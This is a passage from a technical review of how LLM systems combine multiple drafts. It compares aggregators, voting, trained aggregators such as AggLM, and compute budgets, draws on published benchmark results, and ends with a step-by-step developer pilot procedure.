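### Experiments that change the aggregator

Wang and colleagues tested each of six models as both proposer and aggregator in a two-layer mixture. To compare aggregators, they kept all six models as proposers and changed only the model that wrote the final answer. To compare proposers, they had one model at a time supply the drafts and Qwen1.5-110B merge them. The AlpacaEval figures below are length-corrected win rates, and the MATH figures are percentages of problems solved. The score for dbrx alone comes from Li and colleagues.

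| Model | AlpacaEval, alone | AlpacaEval, as aggregator | AlpacaEval, as proposer | MATH, alone | MATH, as aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9 | 61.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6 | 59.3 | 53.3 | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| WizardLM-2-8x22B | 51.3 | 52.9 | 63.8 | 54.4 | 57.4 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 30.9 | 48.4 | 54.8 | 28.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.4 | 45.0 | 60.6 | 45.6 | 58.4 |
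| dbrx-instruct | 25.4 | 41.5 | 55.1 | 31.4 | 45.6 |

Every model did better with the drafts than without them, but on AlpacaEval the choice of aggregator changed the result by 20 points, about twice as much as the choice of proposer. With Mixtral, Llama-3 or dbrx as the aggregator, the system used seven model calls and still scored below WizardLM alone, even though WizardLM had written one of the six drafts.

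A model's score when it answers alone only roughly predicts how well it aggregates. WizardLM was the best of the six models alone and the best proposer, but reading the others' drafts raised its score by only 1.6 points. The models' ranking as aggregators correlates at 0.77 with their ranking alone and at −0.09 with their ranking as proposers, though six models are too few for a firm estimate. How well a model aggregates also depends on the task. Llama-3, which Wang and colleagues describe as effective in both roles, was the second-worst aggregator on AlpacaEval and the best on MATH.

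The differences between aggregators were smaller in mathematics. The six models scored between 28.2% and 54.4% alone, between 45.6% and 58.4% with one layer of drafts, and between 52.2% and 58.0% with two. Extra layers may make up for a weak final model, because several stronger models have already contributed to the drafts it reads. On AlpacaEval, replacing Qwen1.5-110B with GPT-4o as the final model in the three-layer system raised the length-corrected win rate only from 65.1% to 65.7%, although GPT-4o scores almost 14 points higher alone. Without the length correction, the win rate rose from 59.8% to 78.7%, so the measured benefit of GPT-4o depends on whether the score is corrected for its longer answers.

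Li and colleagues had Qwen2-7B, a general model, merge six drafts from a model specialized in code or mathematics. They then had each specialized model merge its own drafts.

| Benchmark | Specialist alone | General model alone | General model merges | Specialist merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUX (reasoning about code) | 49.51 | 36.25 | 50.75 | 52.62 |
| MATH | 69.57 | 53.81 | 68.42 | 69.80 |

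On MATH, passing the mathematics model's drafts through the weaker general model lowered accuracy by 1.15 points, or about 58 of the 5,000 problems. The runs aren't quite comparable, because Li and colleagues shortened the mathematics model's drafts to fit its context window when it worked alone or merged them, and it merged three drafts instead of six. The loss from using the weaker aggregator could therefore be somewhat larger or smaller.

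The general model could solve only 54% of the MATH problems by itself, but it returned the right answer to 68% after reading the specialist's drafts. Recognising or copying a right solution is evidently easier than producing one, at least when most of the drafts are right. Li and colleagues also gave it thirteen mixtures of drafts from the three models, and none matched the relevant specialist alone on either CRUX or MATH. On general knowledge, where the aggregator was the strongest of the three, eleven of the thirteen beat it. Mixing in poorer drafts explains part of this contrast, but the contrast also suggests that an aggregator makes better use of mixed drafts in a subject where it is strong.

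Li and colleagues predicted the score of the merged answer from the quality and diversity of the proposers. Giving the best proposers more weight improved the fit on general knowledge (R² rose from 0.77 to 0.88) and on code (0.69 to 0.75), as one would expect if an aggregator relies mainly on the better drafts. On MATH, the fit fell from 0.76 to 0.72. They conjecture that the aggregator, a general model, was too weak in mathematics to tell which drafts deserved more trust. This explanation is incomplete, because the same model was also 13 points behind the specialist in code, where the weighting helped.

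Where they could, Li and colleagues avoided using an aggregator weaker than the models that wrote the drafts. Two Gemma 2 models far outscored Qwen1.5-110B on AlpacaEval, so they had each of the two merge its own four drafts. The scores rose from 76.7 to 78.5 and from 72.4 to 75.0.

### A threshold for the aggregator

Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, proposes a formula for how good an aggregator has to be before a varied team of models beats the best single one. Let M be the average quality of the team's drafts, O the average quality of the best draft in each set, and μ the quality of the best model alone. A selector that picks at random achieves M on average, and a perfect one achieves O. Maryanskyy defines the quality of a selector, s, as the fraction of this distance that it covers, so the expected quality of its choice is

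Q = s·O + (1 − s)·M

The team beats the best model when Q is greater than μ, that is, when s exceeds

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

The formula assumes that M is below μ and O is above it. If the drafts average 0.60, the best draft averages 0.90 and the best model alone scores 0.75, the threshold is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5.

Maryanskyy doesn't consider different wordings, but all the quantities in the formula can change with them. Suppose a worse wording lowers the average draft to 0.40, the best draft to 0.70 and the best model to 0.60. The threshold for s rises to 0.67. A selector with s = 0.6 scores 0.78 on the good wording, which is 0.03 above the best model, and 0.58 on the bad one, which is 0.02 below it. Adding the team would therefore make the worst result worse, even though it would help the typical user.

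The aggregator's quality can fall at the same time. In the example with four drafts, the weak aggregator covers 81% of the distance from an average draft to the best one on the good wording, but only 27% on the bad wording. A developer who measured s once, on ordinary phrasings, would greatly overestimate it for the users who most need the aggregator's help.

In the main experiment, Maryanskyy compared five arrangements on 42 open-ended tasks in seven categories, such as debugging code, ethics and policy, and summarising. Each team wrote three drafts. In three of the arrangements, a panel of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3p2 compared the drafts in pairs and picked one. In one of the other two, the proposers voted for the best draft, and in the other, Claude Sonnet merged the drafts. The same panel then scored each result against an answer from Claude Opus, with 0.5 meaning parity.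 As a check, Maryanskyy repeated the scoring with judges that had not helped choose the answers.

| Drafts | Aggregator | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Panel picks one | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel picks one | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three from Opus | Panel picks one | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposers vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
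| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet merges | 0.179 | 0.312 |

With the same three proposers, the win rate ranged from 0.179 to 0.810 depending on how their drafts were used, which is strong evidence that the aggregation step matters. The independent judges rank the arrangements in the same order, except that two close to parity change places. The sizes of the advantages and disadvantages are less reliable, because the original panel was scoring its own choices, and they shrink by roughly half or more with independent judges. One of the three independent judges called almost every comparison a tie, so the right-hand column comes from the other two.

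Maryanskyy concludes that developers should select drafts instead of merging them. The experiment doesn't isolate that choice, because a panel of three models did the selecting and a single model, from the tier below Opus, did the merging. The low score for merging may be another effect of using an aggregator weaker than its proposers. Having Opus merge the drafts would have helped separate the two explanations. Maryanskyy also states that neither of the earlier mixture-of-agents studies varied the aggregation method, but Wang and colleagues did, and they found that merged answers beat selected ones when Qwen1.5-110B did both the merging and the selecting.

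The tie for three Opus drafts is also weaker evidence than it looks. The reference answer was itself the best single output of an Opus-only run, so the comparison was between two answers chosen in much the same way, and a tie is the expected result. Maryanskyy interprets the tie as proof that repeated drafts from one model give a selector no useful differences to choose between, but Self-MoA's gains over single answers suggest that they do.

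The team with Claude Haiku did best even though Haiku is the weakest of the proposers. Maryanskyy labels this exploratory and suggests that a clearly worse draft makes the best one easier to spot. Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, so the difference might instead come from losing GPT-5.4's drafts. Either way, one weak draft seems to do little harm when the selector is good.

The numerical threshold remains poorly tested. A pilot study of eight tasks estimated it at 0.567, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.65. The main experiment can't confirm this estimate because Maryanskyy inferred each selector's quality from the final win rates, so under the formula any selector whose choices beat the best model is above the threshold by definition. A real test would gradually weaken the judges and measure their quality separately from the outcome. Maryanskyy proposes the gradual weakening as future work.

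### Training a model to aggregate

If a weak aggregator is the bottleneck, a developer can train it for the task. Zhao and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, which has a model try a task repeatedly and makes rewarded attempts more likely. Their aggregator, AggLM, starts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. They sampled 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems and divided the solutions to each problem into sets of eight. The aggregator read a set and wrote its own solution, earning a reward of 1 if its answer was right and 0 otherwise.

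The mix of training sets mattered. Zhao and colleagues call a set hard if its most common answer is wrong and easy otherwise. Most sets are easy, so a model trained mainly on them has little incentive to learn anything beyond following the majority. A model trained only on hard sets rarely gets a reward, so it has little to learn from. Zhao and colleagues kept all the hard sets and varied the number of easy ones.

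| Easy sets added, relative to hard sets | AIME 2025, % correct |
|---|---|
| No training | 44.85 |
| None | 46.06 |
| 5% | 48.65 |
| 50% | 50.00 |
| All available (270%) | 46.70 |

This balance matters for the worst wording because a bad wording tends to leave the correct drafts outnumbered, and an aggregator that has learned mainly from easy sets will be least prepared for that.

On AIME 2025, a single draft from Qwen3-1.7B was correct 35.68% of the time, and a vote over eight drafts was correct 45.89% of the time. The untrained aggregator did slightly worse than the vote, and the trained one did about four points better. The trained aggregator's gain over voting was largest when few drafts agreed and disappeared when most drafts agreed. Training the same small model to answer the same problems directly raised its single-answer accuracy only to 37.19%, so the benefit came from learning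 to aggregate, not just from more practice in mathematics.

AggLM also worked on drafts from a model much better than itself. Single drafts from Qwen3-8B were right 69.27% of the time on AIME 2025, about twice as often as the aggregator's own backbone, and AggLM raised this to 79.70%. A vote reached 78.70%, so most of the gain didn't require an aggregator. The difference was larger on the 2024 HMMT contest, where the vote reached 44.58% and AggLM 53.01%. Together with the general model's results on MATH, this shows that an aggregator can help even if it is worse than the proposers at solving the problems. Size isn't enough either, since a 72-billion-parameter scoring model choosing among the small model's eight drafts was right 40.35% of the time on AIME 2025, well below the vote.

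One published transcript shows how hard it can be to depart from the drafts. The problem asks for the area of a region, and none of the eight drafts has the right answer. AggLM computes 507√3, which gives the correct final answer, 510. It then considers switching to 508 because another solution gives that answer, but stays with 510 while writing that it isn't sure.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refine*, instead train an aggregator by imitation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes four drafts for each mathematics problem, and a larger teacher model uses them to write an improved solution. The small model then learns to produce the teacher's solution from the same drafts. The training data deliberately includes problems for which all four drafts are wrong. Half of the examples contain no drafts and are used to train the model to solve problems directly, so that its own drafts improve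 too.

Before training, merging four drafts was no better than voting on them, with both averaging 39.4% over five mathematics benchmarks. Afterwards, voting averaged 70.5% and merging 73.6%. Most of the improvement came from better drafts, since single answers rose from 35.9% to 64.3%. A smaller experiment separates the two kinds of training, using 20,000 examples each time and testing on AIME 2024:

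| Training examples | One draft | Four drafts merged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Direct solutions only | 38.3 | 44.3 |
| Merging only | 26.4 | 45.0 |
| Half of each | 37.5 | 51.5 |

In the formula for success, training on direct solutions mainly raises a, and training on merging examples mainly raises k. The two kinds of training gave about the same final accuracy, and a mixture of them did better than either alone.

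The fully trained model had its largest advantage over voting when few drafts were correct. When one of four drafts was correct on AIME 2024, it answered correctly 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for voting. When none was correct, it still succeeded 5.9% of the time. These figures don't measure how much the training contributed. Farmanfarmaian's model had no such training and reached 67.2% with one correct draft, although on different problems. The fully trained model might also have matched the 5.9% by attempting the problems again from scratch, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

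Skill at merging drafts can carry over to new models and tasks. Larger Qwen models trained only on drafts from the 7-billion-parameter model learned to beat a vote over their own drafts. The trained 7-billion-parameter model also beat voting on logic puzzles, although it had been trained to merge drafts only in mathematics. But both training methods need questions with checkable answers, so neither extends directly to essays or advice.

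### What the experiments leave open about wording

Of these studies, only Fu and Barez report a worst score across several wordings of a question, and they never changed the aggregator while holding the drafts fixed. The experiments that did change or train the aggregator use one wording per question in their main results. They show that a better aggregator raises average scores and recovers more of the correct answers that only a minority of drafts gave. The claim that it also raises the worst win-rate is an inference.

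The results for sets with few correct drafts are the closest substitute, because a bad wording should produce more such sets. But in those experiments, correct drafts were rare because the problems were hard. An easy question with misleading phrasing could be easier for the aggregator, which might be able to answer it correctly and overrule the drafts. It could also be harder, because the aggregator is given the same misleading phrasing along with several drafts that interpret it the same way.

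Testing Fu and Barez's conjecture would take fairly little compute. On RobustAlpacaEval, four drafts for each of the eleven wordings of 100 requests come to 4,400 answers, which a tester can reuse for every aggregator. Each aggregator then needs 1,100 further calls. If a stronger aggregator raised the worst win-rate on the same drafts, the conjecture would have direct support.

### Choosing an aggregator

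A developer can choose an aggregator in the same way, by taking questions with known answers, wording each one in several ways, and giving every candidate the same saved drafts. Marking both the drafts and the final answers gives estimates of a, k and r for each wording. If a is low on the worst wordings, a better aggregator will help only through recovery, so the developer should first look for better drafts, for example from other phrasings of the question. If a is high but k is low, the aggregator is losing right answers that are already in the drafts. For open-ended requests, the developer can count a draft as right if a judge prefers it to a reference answer.

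The best proposer is a sensible first choice of aggregator, since a specialist merging its own drafts beat the weaker general aggregator on both code and mathematics. WizardLM's results show why the developer should still test alternatives. If every available aggregator is much weaker than the proposers and the answers are short enough to compare, a vote avoids the problem, because counting doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The developer can also put several wordings of the question into the aggregation prompt, so that the aggregator doesn't depend on the phrasing that misled the proposers, though these experiments didn't test that idea.

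Each candidate should also answer the same questions alone, with the same wordings and the same room to reason. The results for AggLM show why this control matters. Zhao and colleagues gave it drafts that Qwen3-1.7B had written with its long reasoning switched off. On AIME 2024, a single draft was right 11.82% of the time, a vote 18.07% and AggLM 29.96%. Qwen3-1.7B, the model AggLM is built on, was right 50.91% of the time when it answered alone with its reasoning switched on. It also beat AggLM's aggregation of the weak drafts on the other three contests, by between 5 and 16 points.

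The order reverses with better drafts. When the drafts came from the same model with reasoning switched on, AggLM reached 70.69% on AIME 2024, almost 20 points more than the backbone alone. An aggregator may therefore do better if it reads the drafts for most wordings and ignores them for a few. If the system can't recognise those few in advance, the developer has to choose between higher average accuracy and higher minimum accuracy.

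## How model size and compute budget change the benefit

Larger models usually write and judge drafts better, but they also leave fewer errors for a combining method to correct, so it is hard to predict whether these methods help large models more than small ones. Cao and colleagues tested a paraphrase vote on three sizes of Llama-2 and found no trend with size.

### The rerun on a 13-billion-parameter model

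Fu and Barez repeated their comparison of fine-tuning and inference-time methods on Llama-2-13b, with 40 questions drawn at random from RobustAlpacaEval. These are the win-rates for five of the eight methods:

| Method | Worst | Average | Original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.04 | 13.24 | 12.47 |
| LAP (their own method) | 4.01 | 14.08 | 13.31 |
| USC | 1.77 | 14.81 | 6.74 |
| Query rewriting | 2.50 | 5.64 | 2.55 |
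| Mixture-of-agents | 0.00 | 7.82 | 5.47 |

USC had the highest average of all eight methods, but it scored slightly below SFT on Llama-3-8b and Mistral-7b. Fu and Barez infer that the larger model is better at summarising and aggregating drafts.

The rerun can't establish this, because the model family and the set of questions changed along with the size. Llama-2-13b is also older than Llama-3-8b and not obviously more capable. After ordinary fine-tuning (SFT), it averaged 13.24, while the smaller model averaged 15.39 on the full benchmark. The mixture scored 5.4 points below SFT, a wider gap than on either of the smaller models, though it should have benefited too if Llama-2-13b were better at aggregating.

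USC leads SFT by only 1.57 points, and that lead comes entirely from the paraphrases. On the original wording, USC scored about half as high as SFT, as it did on Llama-3-8b (8.14 against 15.06).

The worst win-rates are even less informative. With 40 questions, each question is worth 2.5 points, and three of the eight methods scored exactly 2.50. USC's 1.77 is less than one question, and LAP's 4.01 is less than two. Query rewriting beat USC on this measure even though its average win-rate was well under half of USC's.

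### Four methods at equal compute

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison, using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of one model, Llama 3.1. It tested voting, self-refinement, a mixture-of-agents in which one model writes all the drafts, and debate. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds, then vote. The test set was 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, most with ten options. Budgets ranged up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer with step-by-step reasoning.

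| Method, 70B model | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | – | 64.3% |
| Self-refinement | – | below 64.3% |
| Voting | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models per layer, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Voting stopped improving at about ten samples and debate at four agents, while the mixture was still improving at its largest setting. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that debate stopped improving because each agent keeps every earlier exchange in its prompt, which grows with each round, whereas a model in a mixture reads only the previous layer's outputs.

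Each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about three points, slightly more than the mixture's 2.7-point lead over voting. A paired test would be more sensitive, because both methods answered the same 1,000 questions. The lead is a net difference of 27 questions, which would be statistically significant if exactly one of the two methods was right on no more than about 175 questions. The comparison somewhat favours debate and the mixture, because each has two settings to vary and voting has only one, which gave them more opportunities to score high by chance. However, the mixture also had the best accuracy for its budget on BBH, another reasoning benchmark, which makes a chance result less likely.

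### What counts as equal compute

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports a different result on MMLU-Pro. With an open-weight model and the same number of tokens for each method, neither debate nor mixture-of-agents beat voting, and debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting.

*PACE* also audits nine published studies of systems whose models read one another's output. Such a system beat a single greedy answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it had no advantage over repeated sampling. Results from Choi and colleagues (2025) show how this happens. Across 14 pairs of model and benchmark, single answers averaged 67.0% and a five-agent debate averaged 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote over the five agents' opening answers, before any debate, averaged 74.7%, so the debate itself lowered the score by about three points.

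The two MMLU-Pro experiments also define equal compute differently. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts every token that a model reads or writes. A debate with K agents and T rounds then uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

single answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary call. The first term counts the answers the agents write, and the second counts the answers they read from each other. With four agents, two rounds, a 100-token question and 500-token answers, r is 5/6 and k is 8 + 12 × 5/6 = 18. The agents write eight answers but use as many tokens as 18.

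Wunderlich and colleagues instead estimate computing time, which is much lower for reading a token than for writing one. A graphics processor can process a whole prompt at once, but it has to load the model's weights again for each new token it writes. Under their formulas and hardware assumptions, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. The ratio between commercial prices for writing and reading often falls between these two extremes. The table below shows how many single answers each system is equivalent to by each measure, for the same question and answer lengths. The money column assumes that reading costs a quarter as much as writing.

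| System | Model calls | Cost in time | Cost in money | Cost in tokens | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over ten samples | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate, 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 70.0% |
| Mixture, 3 models, 2 layers | 4 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 70.1% |
| Mixture, 5 models, 4 layers | 16 | 20 | 29 | 62 | 71.4% |

The largest mixture takes as long as 20 single answers but uses as many tokens as 62. This may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, but probably not all of it, since voting in the experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues had stopped improving long before 62 samples.

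The small mixture offers the best tradeoff in the table by all three measures of resource use. Its lead over the vote is within the margin of error, but it uses less than the vote on every measure. With four calls, it gains 5.8 points over a single answer, compared with 7.1 for the large mixture. Wunderlich and colleagues likewise find that about five times the compute of a single answer is enough to get most of the benefit. They recommend voting when the budget is at most the compute for three single answers.

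They also propose using one more model per layer than there are layers. Under this rule, a mixture with l layers makes l² calls, so two, three and four layers take 4, 9 and 16 calls. All three settings were among the most efficient for the 70B model on MMLU-Pro, and two of the three were among the most efficient on BBH and with the 8B model. The differences between neighbouring settings are small compared with the margin of error, so the rule is best treated as a starting point.

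### Many small drafts or one larger answer

Estimated running time scales with the number of parameters, so one answer from the 70B model takes about as long as nine from the 8B model. No method or setting raised the 8B model's accuracy to 53%, while a single 70B answer was right 64.3% of the time. When limited to the estimated running time of one 70B answer, the best 8B system scored about 13 points lower.

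Wunderlich and colleagues point out that they compressed each weight in both models to four bits, which may have harmed the smaller model more. They also cite earlier studies in which small models with many samples beat much larger ones. A developer without enough memory for the larger model has to use the smaller one in any case.

They then mixed the two sizes in the largest mixture, which has five models per layer and four layers:

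| | 8B proposers | 70B proposers |
|---|---|---|
| 8B final aggregator | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| 70B final aggregator | 52.9% | 71.4% |

The 70B model scored 11.4 points lower when it aggregated the small models' drafts than when it answered alone.

Wunderlich and colleagues conclude that the size of the proposers matters more than the size of the aggregator. This doesn't mean that aggregation is easy, because in a four-layer mixture the models they call proposers also merge drafts in the second and third layers. The final aggregator writes only one of the 16 answers, and with 70B proposers it receives five drafts that large models have already merged twice. A two-layer mixture would separate the roles better.

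Adding small models to large ones didn't help either. With a 70B final aggregator, accuracy rose from 52.9% when none of the five proposers was a 70B model to 65.7% with two, 67.5% with three and 71.4% with all five. Three 70B proposers in two layers, without any small models, reached 70.1% with a quarter of the calls.

### Returns on strong models

In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) argues that repeated sampling has become wasteful as models have improved. Going from one sample to 20 raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score by only 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. On the mathematics test MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

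Raising accuracy from 98% to 99.6% removes four-fifths of the errors, which could be worth 15 times the price for a product in which each error is costly. However, the evidence is limited. If the Pro test used 250 questions, as the Flash-Lite tests did, errors fell from five to one. On HotpotQA, Flash-Lite answered only one more question correctly.

Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell slightly beyond 15 samples, which Loo attributes to occasional wrong drafts. The selection method is another possible cause. As in USC, a model picked the most consistent answer, and it may have done so less reliably as the prompt grew.

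Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the gain from voting as a share of the errors available to correct:

share of errors removed = (acc₈ − acc₁) / (1 − acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of one draft, and acc₈ is the accuracy of a vote over eight drafts. The study compared four open models that reason at length before answering with four that don't. Two Qwen3 models appear in both groups, because a setting turns their reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

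On MATH-500, voting removed almost the same share of errors from the reasoning models (25.0%) as from the others (24.9%). On four other benchmarks, it removed 16.3% of errors with reasoning and 9.1% without. Voting still added fewer points for the reasoning models on MATH-500, 1.1 compared with 3.5, because these stronger models had fewer errors to remove.

Reasoning made the remaining errors more alike. For the larger Qwen3 model on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same question matched 30% of the time with reasoning off and 49% with it on. Matching wrong answers are harder to outvote, so Althoubi looked at the questions on which fewer than half of the eight drafts were right. In the two Qwen3 models, reasoning reduced the share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6%. Across all eight models, the vote was right on 9.8% of these questions with reasoning and 14.4% without, though this difference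 could be chance (p = 0.10). On questions that a model mostly got right, the vote was wrong at most 0.2% of the time.

These results suggest that fewer wordings will mislead a stronger model, but that voting will seldom correct the errors caused by those that still do. If a wording makes most drafts wrong, a vote over more drafts from that wording has perhaps a one in ten chance of reaching the right answer. This is an extrapolation, because Althoubi used one wording per question.

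Few published tests of combining answers cover the newest commercial models, and those by Wu and colleagues and by Mehta gave mixed results. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, so these results don't rule out larger gains there.

### Where the gain is largest

Combining answers may help most when a model often fails but can still tell good drafts from bad ones. Voting instead requires the right answer to be the most common one. On a two-answer question, a vote over nine independent drafts raises accuracy by 20 points if each draft has a 70% chance of being right, but by at most one point if each has a 99% chance.

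The original study of voting shows this pattern across model sizes. Wang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a vote over 40 samples on GSM8K word problems and on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic test. The shares of errors removed are calculated from their scores.

| Model | GSM8K | Gain | Errors removed | MultiArith | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 3.2 | 3% | 10.7 → 15.0 | 4.3 | 5% |
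| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 10.6 | 13% | 51.8 → 75.7 | 23.9 | 50% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 17.9 | 41% | 94.7 → 99.3 | 4.6 | 87% |

On MultiArith, the gain was largest for the middle-sized model, which solved about half of the problems with a single answer. On GSM8K, the gain kept growing up to the largest model, which solved 56.5% of the problems with a single answer. The share of errors removed rose with model size on both tests.

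Sorting questions by difficulty shows a similar pattern for a single model. Wunderlich and colleagues had the 70B model answer each MMLU-Pro question 20 times. They called a question easy if more than 75% of the answers were right and hard if fewer than 25% were. The right-hand scores are averages over all systems that used 15 to 20 times the compute of a single answer.

| Questions | Single answer | 15–20 times the compute | Gain | Errors removed |
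|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Medium | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 18% |
| Hard | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 | 10% |

The hypothesis predicts the largest gain on medium questions, but hard questions gained about as much. Part of the gain on hard questions may come from how the questions were sorted. If the same 20 answers also supply the single-answer scores, some questions count as hard because the model was unlucky, and it would do better on them in a new attempt. Even so, the model still got five out of six hard questions wrong at the highest budgets. Extra compute removed a much larger share of the errors on easy questions, where a failure is more likely to be bad luck.

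For the smallest models, the benefit is unreliable. Yang and colleagues tested models of up to a billion parameters and found that a vote over five samples changed accuracy by between −3 and +7 points. The loss came from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with compressed weights, on which voting fixed eight answers out of 200 and spoiled fourteen, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.29). Across models, in 80% to 90% of the cases where voting spoiled an answer, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes.

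*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It found that coordinating several agents brought diminishing returns once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The effect also varied greatly with the type of task, from +80.8% performance on one benchmark to −70.0% on another.

The 45% threshold doesn't hold in every setting. The 70B Llama model was already right 64.3% of the time and still gained seven points. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the threshold on tasks in which an agent has to help a user under a written policy, and a single agent did better at every level of ability. The paper attributes this to users revealing information turn by turn, which makes it hard to divide the work in advance. Only two of its test conditions were clearly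 below 45%, so it is weak evidence about the range where coordination should help most.

Theory may explain this kind of limit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models debate with the same equation as self-correction. Under that equation, repeated rounds move accuracy towards a limit, so a language model that starts above it gets worse. The limit depends on the model and the task, so a single threshold probably doesn't apply to all systems.

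None of these results tests the ability to judge drafts, the other half of the hypothesis, separately from the ability to answer. The clearest large gain comes from a task where software judges the drafts. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) used puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Their system has several agents look for patterns, then writes candidate programs and runs them on each puzzle's solved examples. DeepSeek V3.2, with its reasoning mode off, solved 15.5% of 400 puzzles in one attempt. The system solved 57.5% for $0.25 per puzzle, and a version that looked for new patterns after a failure solved 67.25% for $0.62. Both system scores allow two guesses per puzzle, so they somewhat overstate the gain.

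### Setting the number of drafts and layers

A developer can choose a budget with a pilot on questions that have known answers. With 300 questions in five wordings each and 20 drafts per wording, the pilot needs 30,000 answers, which cost about $16 at the prices assumed earlier for a small model ($525 per million answers). The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the questions by difficulty, using half of the drafts for each wording. Measure accuracy on the other half, so that lucky drafts don't affect both.
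2. Simulate votes over three, five and ten drafts by repeatedly choosing that many from the stored ones. This shows where accuracy levels off without generating any new answers.
3. Calculate how often a set of drafts contains a right answer. If c of n stored drafts are right, a random set of k contains at least one with probability 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).
4. Test a larger model at the same cost, with one answer or with as many as the budget allows.
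5. If the answers need merging, try three proposers and one aggregator. Move to nine calls only if four calls already beat the vote and the larger model.

Step 3 shows whether to spend money on drafts or on selection. Moghe and Chin found that their selection method already achieved about 95% of what a perfect selector could, so better ranking would hardly help. They instead changed how the system looked for patterns, and accuracy rose by almost ten points. If the drafts often include a right answer that the system fails to return, though, the developer should improve the aggregator.

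For step 4, *PACE* gives a useful rule for comparing methods whose resource use doesn't match exactly. A system has shown an advantage only if it beats a baseline that uses at least as much of every resource being compared. If a baseline that uses no more than the system does equally well, the system has no advantage over simpler methods at that budget. The developer should decide beforehand whether to compare money, time or tokens, because the large mixture above uses as much as 20 single answers by one measure and 62 by another.

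The context window sets a hard limit on the number of drafts a model can combine at once. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) writes this limit as Nm ≤ W, where N is the number of messages, m is their length and W is the context window of the model that reads them. Eight drafts of 500 tokens take up 4,000 tokens, not counting the question and instructions. Shorter drafts or more layers can get around the limit, but the paper's theory predicts that extra drafts and layers add little once a system approaches its saturation point.

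The developer should stop raising the budget when another increase no longer yields a worthwhile improvement in the score on each question's worst wording. The average score is a poor guide because it can rise while the score on the worst wording falls. If ten drafts beat five on average but not on the worst wording, the extra five would be better used on other wordings.

A system can also stop early on individual questions. With a limit of nine drafts, it can stop as soon as five agree, because the remaining drafts can't change the result. If each draft is right 90% of the time, this takes between five and six drafts on average. Looser stopping rules save more drafts. Loo cites Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), a method that used up to 7.9 times fewer drafts and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

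Rules of this kind save money but don't seem to improve answers. Bahuguna estimated that choosing the best number of samples for each question would raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on hard science questions by 10 to 12 points over a single answer, but that choice requires knowing the right answers. None of 22 rules that relied on agreement among the early samples did meaningfully better than always voting over 64 samples.

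When a vote ends without a clear winner, the system can send the question to a larger model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that overriding the vote with another model's answer could improve a weaker model, but did not find that this was better than using the more accurate model alone. The pilot can test whether it is at least cheaper. If an answer costs 1 unit from the small model and 9 from the larger one, taking five small-model drafts and passing on 30% of the questions costs 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.7 units per question, against 9 for always using the larger model. Passing on more than 44% costs more than using the larger model alone. In the uncompressed models that Yang and colleagues tested, the winner had at most two votes out of five on 47% of questions for one model and 72% for the other, so a system that passed on all of these questions would exceed that limit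 with either model.

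## Testing with altered questions and misleading drafts

Most benchmarks use clean questions and drafts that are not deliberately misleading. Real users make typing mistakes, which affect every draft at once, and a proposer may supply a badly wrong draft. A developer should test a finished system with both, and look for the few questions on which it gives worse answers even though its average score has improved.

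### Misspelled questions

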